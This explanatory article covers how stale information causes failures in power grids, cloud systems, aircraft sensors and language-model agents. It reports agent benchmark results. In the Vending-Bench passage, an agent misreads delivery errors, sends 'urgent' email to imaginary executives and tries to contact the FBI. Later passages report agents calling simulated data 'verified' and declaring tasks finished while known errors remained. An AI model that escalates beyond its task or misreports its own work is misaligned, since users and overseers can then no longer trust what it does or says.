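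A reading's age doesn't determine whether it is correct. A week-old record of a closed valve is still right if nobody has touched the valve. *Update for Decisions, Not Freshness* (2026) notes that researchers therefore also use the "age of incorrect information", which measures how long a stored state has been wrong. An agent in operation can't calculate this because it doesn't know the true state, but someone testing the agent can.

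### Silence as good news: the blackout of August 2003

The error depends on age in this simple way only if when the sensor reports doesn't depend on what it measures. An alarm system violates this condition by design, since it sends a message only when something is wrong. Operators can reasonably take silence to mean that nothing is wrong as long as the alarm system works, but they can't tell from the silence alone whether it has stopped working.

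This happened on 14 August 2003 at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and contributed to a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from logs, recordings and interviews. Three other organisations were watching parts of the same grid: MISO, the regional coordinator responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy; AEP, a neighbouring utility; and PJM, AEP's coordinator. A line "trips" when protective switches disconnect it. All times are Eastern Daylight Time.

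| Time | What happened | What people believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator, which fits a model of the grid to incoming measurements, gave a solution with too much error. Its model showed a disconnected line as in service | An analyst corrected the line by 13:00, forgot to turn the five-minute automatic runs back on, and went to lunch |
| 14:02 | The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio touched a tree and tripped | MISO's model still showed it in service |
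| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in | The operators took the silence that followed to mean that nothing had changed |
| 14:32 | AEP phoned about a line it shared with FirstEnergy, which had tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of it and did not pursue the matter |
| 14:54 | The backup alarm server failed, 13 minutes after the main one | An automatic page alerted the computer staff, who did not tell the operators |
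| 15:05 | FirstEnergy's Harding-Chamberlin line tripped | Neither FirstEnergy's operators nor MISO's noticed |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restarted the main server | Diagnostics showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed it. The alarms were still frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP phoned again to confirm the 14:27 trip | A FirstEnergy operator replied that with no alarms, they saw no problem |
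| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line tripped | MISO phoned at 15:36 about an overload, at first unaware that the line was out |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP tripped for good | At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" |
| 15:56 | PJM phoned about an overload on the Sammis-Star line | FirstEnergy thought the trouble lay outside its system |
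| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star tripped | The blackout began to spread across the region |

The operators had no working alarms for 88 minutes and apparently did not know it. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. FirstEnergy's analysis suggested that the alarm program had stalled on a single event while new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup and probably made that fail too.

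Most of FirstEnergy's other instruments and data links still worked, and its computers kept sending accurate measurements to MISO and AEP. Both therefore had better information about parts of FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did. When MISO and AEP phoned, the operators dismissed the calls because they had seen no alarms. They could have found the correct current status on their own screens, but nobody had told them to look for it.

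MISO's trouble began with stale records of which lines were in service. The Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but its wrong status visibly stopped the state estimator from reaching a solution. At 15:09 an operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service, and the engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to solve the model on that assumption. A phone call to PJM at about 15:30 corrected the mistake, and the estimator was running automatically again by 16:04, two minutes before the blackout spread.

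Another of MISO's tools, which monitored key groups of lines, failed without any such sign. After 15:05 it kept producing results from a model in which Harding-Chamberlin was still in service, so it gave no warning that losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another line.

Trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall caused the first line failures, not stale information. The three major lines that tripped between 15:05 and 15:41 were all carrying less than their emergency limits. But because their information was stale, the operators lost the time to respond. The investigators' modelling showed that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped could have averted the wider blackout.

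It is less certain that better-informed operators would have made such a drastic cut. FirstEnergy had not trained them on simulated emergencies, and they disconnected no customers even after 15:45, when the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, NERC, also rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a root cause and attributes the blackout to decisions and inaction by people and organisations.

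### True when checked, false when acted on

A system can check that its information is current and still act on old information, if enough time passes between the check and the action. This led to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on.

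Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. One component, the Planner, regularly drew up a new plan of which machines the directory should list. Three independent copies of a second component, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The failure needed two Enactors, one unusually slow and one fast:

1. The slow Enactor took a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan already in force, which was true.
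2. It then ran into long delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. The fast Enactor applied one of those newer plans everywhere. It then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check.
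5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and so removed every network address from the entry.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not open connections through that address. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., and customers were able to reconnect over the next 15 minutes as their stored copies of the bad entry expired.

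Each update was a transaction, so it took effect completely or not at all. This guaranteed that the plan at each address was consistent, but the plan could still be old. The Enactor needed to compare versions in the same indivisible step as the write, replacing the current plan only if its version number was lower than that of the plan being applied. The clean-up needed a similar check before deleting a plan, because it inferred from a plan's age that the plan was no longer in use. AWS disabled the automation worldwide and promised to fix the flaw before turning it back on.

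### Defences and what they cost

The sensor should timestamp each reading when it takes the measurement. A timestamp added on arrival leaves out the time in transit, and one added by the display leaves out even more of the delay. After FirstEnergy's servers failed, the paper in the control room's strip charts kept scrolling while the pens drew the last valid measurement as a flat line. The time axis came from the printer, so one old value looked like a series of new ones. A calculated result needs the timestamp of its oldest essential input. If it were stamped with the time of the calculation instead, the output of MISO's monitoring tool would have looked current after every run.

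A source timestamp gives a reading's correct age only if the sensor's clock agrees with the agent's. If the sensor's clock runs five minutes ahead, every reading looks five minutes younger than it is. Timestamps also don't reveal a stuck sensor, which can keep sending the same wrong value with the correct time attached.

A heartbeat is a message sent on a fixed schedule so that the receiver can tell a failed sender from one with nothing to report. If heartbeats come every 10 seconds and the receiver raises an alarm after missing three, it will detect a failed sender in about half a minute. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no way to report its own failure. A simple heartbeat from the server might not have revealed it either, since the diagnostics at 15:08 found every process running while the alarms stayed frozen. A better heartbeat would send a harmless test event through the whole alarm system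 every minute and confirm that it reached the operators' screens.

Heartbeats add traffic, which can delay every other message on a busy link, and they can fail even when the thing they monitor is healthy. During the AWS outage, a system that tested load balancers (machines that spread traffic across servers) started using new machines before their network settings had arrived. Some tests failed even though both the load balancers and the servers behind them were working. The automation took healthy equipment out of service, put it back when the next test passed, and then removed it again, until engineers turned off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m.

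Expiry can also take working equipment out of use. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the outage the checks failed and leases began to run out. Running virtual computers carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered, the leasing system had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out before they finished, and new attempts lengthened the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and restored the last lease at 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB's recovery. Designers who add expiry times therefore have to test what happens when everything expires at once. Longer leases or staggered renewals would help, but a longer lease also means trusting old information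 for longer.

A version check at the moment of action prevents an old decision from overwriting a newer one. The agent includes in its write the version on which it based its decision, and the database rejects the write if the record has changed. Rejected work has to start again, and a slow agent competing with fast ones may be rejected repeatedly. Language-model agents face the same gap between decision and action. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes linking each observation to its source, while *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) judges a decision when the agent carries it out. In physical systems, the check and the action can't be a single indivisible step, because a tank keeps filling while the agent reads the gauge and moves the valve. The agent can only take a fresh reading immediately before acting and allow for the change that could occur in between.

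The display should have a separate state for "unknown". If an alarm panel shows only "alarm" and "no alarm", it has to show lost data as one or the other, usually "no alarm". A panel that greyed out old values and showed their age would have given FirstEnergy's operators a reason to take AEP's calls seriously. But on an unreliable link, values may turn grey so often that operators learn to ignore it. Software that expects a number also needs a rule for handling gaps, or a programmer may fill them with zero or the last value.

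Such a rule covers only data that is recognisably missing. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system returned invalid data instead, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

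## Revising beliefs when the world has moved on

A database can compare version numbers before it overwrites a record, but a language-model agent's beliefs about the world usually have no version numbers because the agent stores them as text.

### A picture of the world in prose

At each step, the software around the model sends it the task, its earlier actions and their results, and the model chooses the next action. When this history grows too long, the software drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. Many agents also keep searchable notes. A note that reads "40 cans in storage" looks the same after an hour as after a week. Unless something marks its age, the model has to infer from context whether it is still true.

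Backlund and Petersson (2025) built an agent of this kind to run a simulated vending-machine business in *Vending-Bench*. In most of their experiments, the model received the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history and could store more in a scratchpad and two databases. It ordered goods by email, the goods arrived a few days later, and a second agent moved them from storage into the machine. Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by between five minutes and five hours, so the number of messages since an observation was a poor guide to its age.

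Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average. It wrote itself a long summary every day but never read the summaries back. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, one false belief about a delivery grew into a collapse:

1. The model concluded that its orders had arrived when they were still on the way. The simulation announces each delivery by email, and a tool shows what is in storage.
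2. It told the second agent to restock the machine. This produced errors, because there was nothing to stock.
3. It treated the trouble as a system failure, searched for a support team that did not exist, and sent an "urgent" email to imaginary executives.
4. It also believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The real condition was ten days in a row of unpaid fees. It announced that it was closing the business.
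5. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee. The model had recorded the business as closed, so it could not make sense of the charge, and it tried to contact the FBI.

The model took the restocking errors as a sign that something had broken, when they were evidence that the goods had not arrived. Once that explanation was in the history, it shaped how the model read everything that followed. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the history became too long to show in full, so lost memory probably does not explain them. Epoch AI's summary, *Vending-Bench 2*, describes a harder successor that runs for a simulated year and adds delays and adversarial suppliers.

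### Keeping probabilities instead

An agent can instead keep a probability b(s) for every possible state s of the world and update it with Bayes' rule. With the transition probabilities T and observation probabilities O from the opening section, each update has two steps. The agent first predicts how the world may have changed since its last action a:

b̄(s′) = Σ<sub>s</sub> T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

It then corrects the prediction with the new observation x, and divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1:

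b′(s′) ∝ O(x | s′, a) b̄(s′).

Suppose an order has a 30% chance of arriving each day until it arrives, and the agent knows that it had not arrived by Monday evening. Without any new observation, the prediction step raises the probability that the order has arrived to 30% by Tuesday evening, 51% by Wednesday evening and 66% by Thursday evening. This step discounts Monday's observation at the rate the world changes, so the agent doesn't need a separate expiry time.

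Now suppose that an attempt to restock fails on Tuesday, and that such attempts fail 95% of the time when the goods are missing and 10% of the time when they are there. The probability that the goods have arrived falls from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, put this calculation in a small program outside the language model. The model receives the resulting probabilities but not the history. They argue that two histories can justify the same belief, yet a model that reads them as text may act differently because the wording differs. They prove that hiding the history removes this problem, but they don't prove that the model will choose well once it has the right probabilities.

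The main test was a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two sounds that agree, the probability of choosing correctly is 97% and the average is +6.7, so listening again is worth losing another point.

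With GPT-4o as the model, the agent that received probabilities chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. The agent that saw only the latest sound and the agent that kept its belief in words each chose it in 32, and both opened a door immediately in every game. The first agent's advantage is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for its average return (−4.4 to 8.2) overlaps the others' interval, and it chose correctly in only 84% of another 25 games. On a second task, a simulated network attack with 64 possible states, the returns did not clearly differ, and the agent that kept its belief in words had the highest average.

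Neither task tests what happens when the world changes. The tiger stays where it is when the agent listens, and the attack simulation also treated the hidden state as fixed, so removing the prediction step made little difference. Because of budget limits, Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only three of the seven agents they had planned to compare. They left out the usual design, in which the model reads a growing log, so their results don't show whether explicit probabilities work better than that design.

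The method also needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. In general, the work per update grows with the square of the number of states. It is practical for tracking a delivery or a valve, but not everything an office assistant knows about its user.

### Noticing that time has passed

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents call a tool again when they should. They wrote 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from stock prices to published regulations. Each ended with a question that the agent could answer either from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Every conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again in each version, and the researchers kept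 the 3,016 cases in which a clear majority agreed.

The score averages how often an agent called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, nothing in the text showed how long the gap was, and the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

Timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough clock. A possible cause is that the Qwen3 models rarely reasoned about dates unprompted. Fewer than 4% of their written reasoning texts contained a timestamp, although other research has found that models can reason about dates when a question asks them to.

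The benchmark measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the old result had become wrong. It also leaves out cases that people found hard, so a low score means models failed on fairly clear cases.

### New evidence beside old memories

Elapsed time is one sign that a belief is out of date. Another is a later message that overturns the belief without mentioning it. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then mention a broken leg months later. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict. They built 400 such cases and hid each pair of messages in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. In half of the cases, both messages concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact undermined another, as with the broken leg and the cycling.

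They asked three questions about each case. The first was a direct question about whether the old belief still held. The second was worded as if it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was a request for help with a task, such as planning a week's commute, and mentioned neither message. In each cell of the table, the first number is for conflicts about the same fact and the second is for knock-on conflicts.

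| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

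Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without added memory software, could usually recognise an outdated belief when asked about it, but it mostly went along with questions that assumed the belief was still true. These results cover models released by spring 2026, so newer models may do better.

Some of the benchmark's answers are also debatable. In one case, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the benchmark's answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user might be travelling, so a careful assistant would lower its confidence and ask whether the user has moved.

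Retrieval failures explain only part of the problem. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that stores facts from conversations and retrieves them later. For the first two kinds of question, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time but usually ranked the old evidence first. Even when the new evidence was present, 99% of the answers to questions with a false assumption were wrong. The problem began when LightMem stored the new fact. It found the corresponding old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories for an update, so both versions stayed in the store.

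CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, resolves such conflicts when new evidence arrives. A language model decides whether each related memory should stay active, be marked as historical or unknown, or be replaced with a new value. CUPMEM also searches for memories that the change might affect indirectly. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but still failed most of the practical tasks.

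### Plans that outlive their circumstances

Agents make a similar mistake while carrying out a plan. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which the environment changes partway through. For example, prices may shift while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. In some tasks the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.4% of tasks. Even when models had eight attempts at each task and any success counted, the best score stayed below 50%.

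These scores measure both noticing and replanning, but the failed runs show that noticing was a large part of the difficulty. In a dominant pattern, which Hui and colleagues call stale-state execution, agents repeated the same calls with similar arguments, such as a request for a route that had just closed, without checking the current state. Other agents saw the error message but mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault. Others adapted their plan but stopped as soon as one tool reported success, although the task was incomplete. This mistake resembles the one with the valve light at Three Mile Island.

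In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents rarely used the evidence they had. Evidence against the error was present in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Usually, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

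When agents detected a problem, they typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. Errors also had plenty of time to spread. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections studied, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

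Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs. A separate copy read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, giving the exact step or line for each event. For the same 88 runs, Wang and colleagues compared where Claude marked the start of the error with the decisive mistake marked by human annotators. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs, and Claude's was later in only 11 runs. This is reasonable agreement, since the two labels mark slightly different things.

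No human checked Claude's judgements about whether evidence was present and whether anyone used it, so the 72% and 88% are less certain. The sample also contains only failures, which excludes agents that noticed contrary evidence and recovered, so the figures don't measure how often agents in general ignore such evidence.

### Marking time and source

The simplest remedy is to show the model how much time has passed, but this alone does little. Cheng and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment might change, with almost no effect. Example rules about when to call a tool again helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most others. Training on the human judgements produced large gains in the models they tried, all with at most 8 billion parameters.

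*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan et al., 2026) compares ways of supplying elapsed time to a model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model to make decisions such as whether to refresh a stored result. Its accuracy was 98.9% with the elapsed time written in the prompt, 93.1% with a numerical signal fed directly into the network, and 55.1% with no time information. When the researchers shuffled the numerical signal among the test cases, accuracy fell to 33.2% because the model followed the false times. They recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, since code applies the rule exactly.

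A wrong date can also mislead an agent that has the correct information. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models an authoritative current record and a stale note. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain stale note, but almost always followed the versions that made the note look most recent. Dating the note one day after the current record was enough to cause this change, and a probe confirmed that the larger models read the dates correctly. Trusting the newest date is a sensible rule, but it only works if the dates were written correctly.

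Memory software can itself produce misleading labels. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a case in Mem0, a widely used memory library, in which the smaller of two models gave an old entry a new label without rewriting the entry's text. A reader who trusts the label then gets the old fact.

An agent that records where each belief came from can check the source. Hu and Ramachandran found that such metadata improved accuracy in all four models, though mostly in the two larger ones. Resolving the conflict before the model saw it brought all four close to perfect accuracy, which is consistent with CUPMEM's gains. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude judged that recording sources would have addressed the error in 38% of runs, chiefly by keeping invented facts out of memory, and that checking beliefs against the environment before acting would have addressed it in 43%. Nobody reran the tasks with these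 controls, so the percentages are estimates of how often they might help.

The most direct evidence on re-reading comes from a training experiment by Hui and colleagues. They had a language model edit successful runs so that the agent in them diagnosed each change, refreshed its picture of the world before continuing and checked the final result. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 10.6% before training, 23.1% after training on the unedited runs and 25.1% after training on the edited ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on changing environments. The edits mainly reduced the average number of tool calls, from 32.7 to 15.3.

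### Repairing the history

A model that rereads its own errors may repeat them, but removing an error from an agent's history also removes part of the agent's record of what it did to the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using a task in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the correct value for each square. They froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. The grid contained the error every time, and only the history differed.

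| History that the model received | Next squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original, including the error | 50% |
| The original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original plus a note naming the error and the correct value | 66% |
| The error rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The history with the truthful note and the rewritten history both contained the correct value, but the note presented it as work still to do and the rewritten history presented it as already done. Models given the rewritten history did worse than those that saw the original mistake. The note and the rewriting also differed in position and apparent author, so we can't attribute the whole gap to truthfulness. Three-quarters of the note's benefit came from the one square it named. In a separate test, a warning that didn't give the correct value had no clear effect.

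A second experiment also varied the state of the world. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had written to a database in a set of simulated everyday apps. They then varied whether the write had taken effect and whether the tool result reported success. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

| State of the database | Result reports success | Result reports failure |
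|---|---|---|
| The write took effect | 49% | 38% |
| The write did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

A true result helped in both rows. When the write had added a database row but the result reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of its runs, compared with 4% when the result was true. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, so its wording may explain some of the difference. Six of the eight models the researchers tested clearly showed the same pattern.

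The experimenters created these mismatches, but mismatches also occur on their own. In the runs that supplied the frozen grids, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid contained a wrong value that an earlier tool result had confirmed as set.

Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point has a similar weakness. Claude judged that restoring it would have been enough in only 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or the instructions, and the restored agent would have repeated it. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test deleting an error, but deletion would also remove the agent's record of what it had changed. It is safer for the software to read the current state first, leave the mistake in the history, and add a dated correction that describes what still needs fixing.

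## Comparing several sensors with one another

Taking a new reading helps only if the sensor works. If a tank's level sensor is stuck at 240 cm, it will keep reporting 240 cm whatever the actual level, so the agent needs another sensor to compare it with.

### What each sensor adds

Suppose the tank has two level sensors, one showing 240 cm and the other 262 cm. Random errors of about 1 cm can't explain the gap, so the agent knows that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which. It can close the valve and call someone. If a third sensor shows 261 cm, the agent has good reason to suspect the one showing 240 cm, because two sensors with unrelated faults would rarely be wrong by the same amount.

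For measured quantities such as a level, the usual method is median selection:

1. Sort the three readings: 240, 261, 262.
2. Use the middle one, 261.
3. Compare each reading with the middle one. If a sensor differs from it by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, stop using that sensor.

If one of the three sensors is faulty, the median stays within the range of the two healthy readings, however large the fault is. The average of the same three readings is 254 cm, and a larger fault would pull it further from the healthy readings. The median is slightly less precise when all three sensors work, with a typical error of 0.67 cm compared with 0.58 cm for the average. With only two sensors left after dropping one, the agent can detect another fault but can't tell which sensor has it.

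Two-out-of-three voting applies the same idea to yes-or-no signals. Suppose the tank has three switches that trip when the liquid is near the brim, and the valve closes when at least two have tripped. Each switch has a probability of 0.001 per filling of failing to trip when it should, and the same probability of tripping when it should not. If the failures are independent, the arrangements compare as follows.

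| Arrangement | Valve stays open when it should close | Valve closes needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two switches, either can close the valve | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| Two switches, both must trip | 0.002 | 0.000001 |
| Three switches, two must trip | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |

The last row comes from the three possible pairs of switches, each with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001 of failing together. Two switches can protect well against only one kind of mistake, so protecting against both takes three.

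### When one cause disables every copy

Suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables all three switches together, such as a technician setting them all too high. Such a common-cause failure has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Unrelated failures of two switches add only about 0.0000027. The total is almost 18 times the figure in the table, and the common cause accounts for 95% of it. Using five switches and requiring three to trip would nearly eliminate the unrelated failures, but the total would still be 0.00005.

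A different kind of sensor can reduce that figure. If either of two identical switches can close the valve, and the same 5% share applies, the probability that both fail to trip is about 0.000051. Adding a third identical switch reduces this to 0.00005. Adding instead a switch that works on a different principle, and shares only 0.5% of its failures with the other two, reduces it to about 0.000005, a tenth of the probability with three identical switches.

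This works only if the different switch can close the valve by itself, which causes more needless stops. In a two-out-of-three vote, the two copies would outvote it whenever they failed together. The 5% and 0.5% are also assumptions, and real shares are hard to measure because such failures are rare. One occurred in 2009, when ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447.

### Two sensors, but no comparison

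In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a critical function acted on only one. The sensors were vanes on either side of the nose that measured the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift. When this angle became high in manual flight with the flaps up, software called MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

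The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, the aircraft had two flight control computers that took turns running MCAS, and each used only the sensor on its own side. The left computer was running MCAS that day, and throughout the flight the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right one, which was working correctly. Engineers had fitted the left sensor the evening before to fix a different fault, and a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it.

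MCAS commanded the nose down at least 26 times. When the pilots used their electric switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

The displays should have shown the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angles differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software enabled this message only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. The message could have helped the engineers, because the same 21° difference was present on the previous flight. But it would not have stopped MCAS, and its checklist listed no actions for pilots.

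The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude to get an independent reading. The controller's radar display showed the altitude transmitted by the aircraft itself, so the first officer could not use the answer to tell which instrument was right.

Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category that did not require a second sensor. It assumed that pilots would respond promptly, and it judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. Its simulator tests covered a stabilizer movement of 0.6°, although the final design allowed up to 2.5° at low speed. KNKT concluded that the activation should have been classed as "hazardous", a more serious category that generally means taking measurements from two sensors.

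The same thing happened with a larger error on 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The left sensor reached 74.5° while the right one showed 15.3°, according to the preliminary investigation report as summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation (2019). All 157 people on board died. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, found that the left vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. Ethiopia's final report left out the evidence for this.

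In both cases, the sensor's reading could be wrong even though its electrical circuit appeared sound. The US aviation regulator's review of the redesign, FAA (2020), calls such data "valid erroneous". The unit that processes the vane's signal can detect a broken wire, but it labels readings from a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor as valid.

After the redesign, each computer receives both angles, and MCAS does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5°. Boeing chose this threshold to allow for the sensors' tolerances and brief, real differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The check could therefore still miss an error of 5°, but it would catch errors of 21° and 59°. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes high, and its command is limited so that the pilots can counter it with the control column.

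The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong. That doesn't matter for MCAS, because the aircraft can continue safely without it, but the pilots need to know because the angle of attack is also used to calculate airspeed and altitude. On the Lion Air flight, the left and right airspeed readings differed by 10 to 15 knots, and the altitude readings by 200 to 500 feet.

Boeing has since developed a way to identify the faulty vane without adding a third vane. Its *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that compare each vane with its expected behaviour. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, then settle near zero as it gains speed. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and alerts the pilots to whether the left or right vane has failed.

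Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This was a manufacturer's test on past failures, so it is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The flight tests described in Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) included the new system. A US law summarised in the Federal Register (2025) requires every 737 MAX to have such a system, or an equivalent, three years after the 737-10 is certified.

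### Three sensors and a gap in the logic

The Airbus A330 continuously compares its three angle-of-attack sensors, but on 7 October 2008 one faulty unit still caused an A330 to dive. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units, which process the sensors' signals, began to send brief false values, or spikes, and labelled them valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains how the flight control computers handled these spikes.

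For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left of the nose and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

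1. The computers compared all three angles 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 crossed the threshold, the computers stopped using the current values and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. At the end of the hold, they took one new average of sensors 1 and 2. They did not compare this sample with sensor 3 or limit how far it could jump.
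4. They then returned to normal averaging, with a limit on how fast the value could change.

This logic handled a lasting fault, because the computers rejected the faulty unit after one second, before the hold ended. It also handled a single spike, which would be over by the end of the hold. But if a spike lasted less than a second and another was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began, the computers accepted the new spike as good data.

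Airbus reproduced what followed in simulations. The angle was 2.3° before the first spike. When the hold ended, sensor 1 showed 50.6° and sensor 2 still showed 2.3°, so the average jumped to about 26°. The computers treated this as an approaching stall and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to push the nose down. The pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The dive threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

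Because the other two units were working, the median would have stayed near 2.3°. Airbus had avoided the median to protect against errors shared by the right-hand sensors, but the more complicated rule left the system vulnerable to a fault in just one unit.

Each flight control computer also had two channels that calculated the same commands and compared results. Different teams had written the channels' software, but from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. The channels sampled it at slightly different times, so their results disagreed and the first computer handed over control of the elevators. The computer that took over used the same logic, and more spikes caused a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first.

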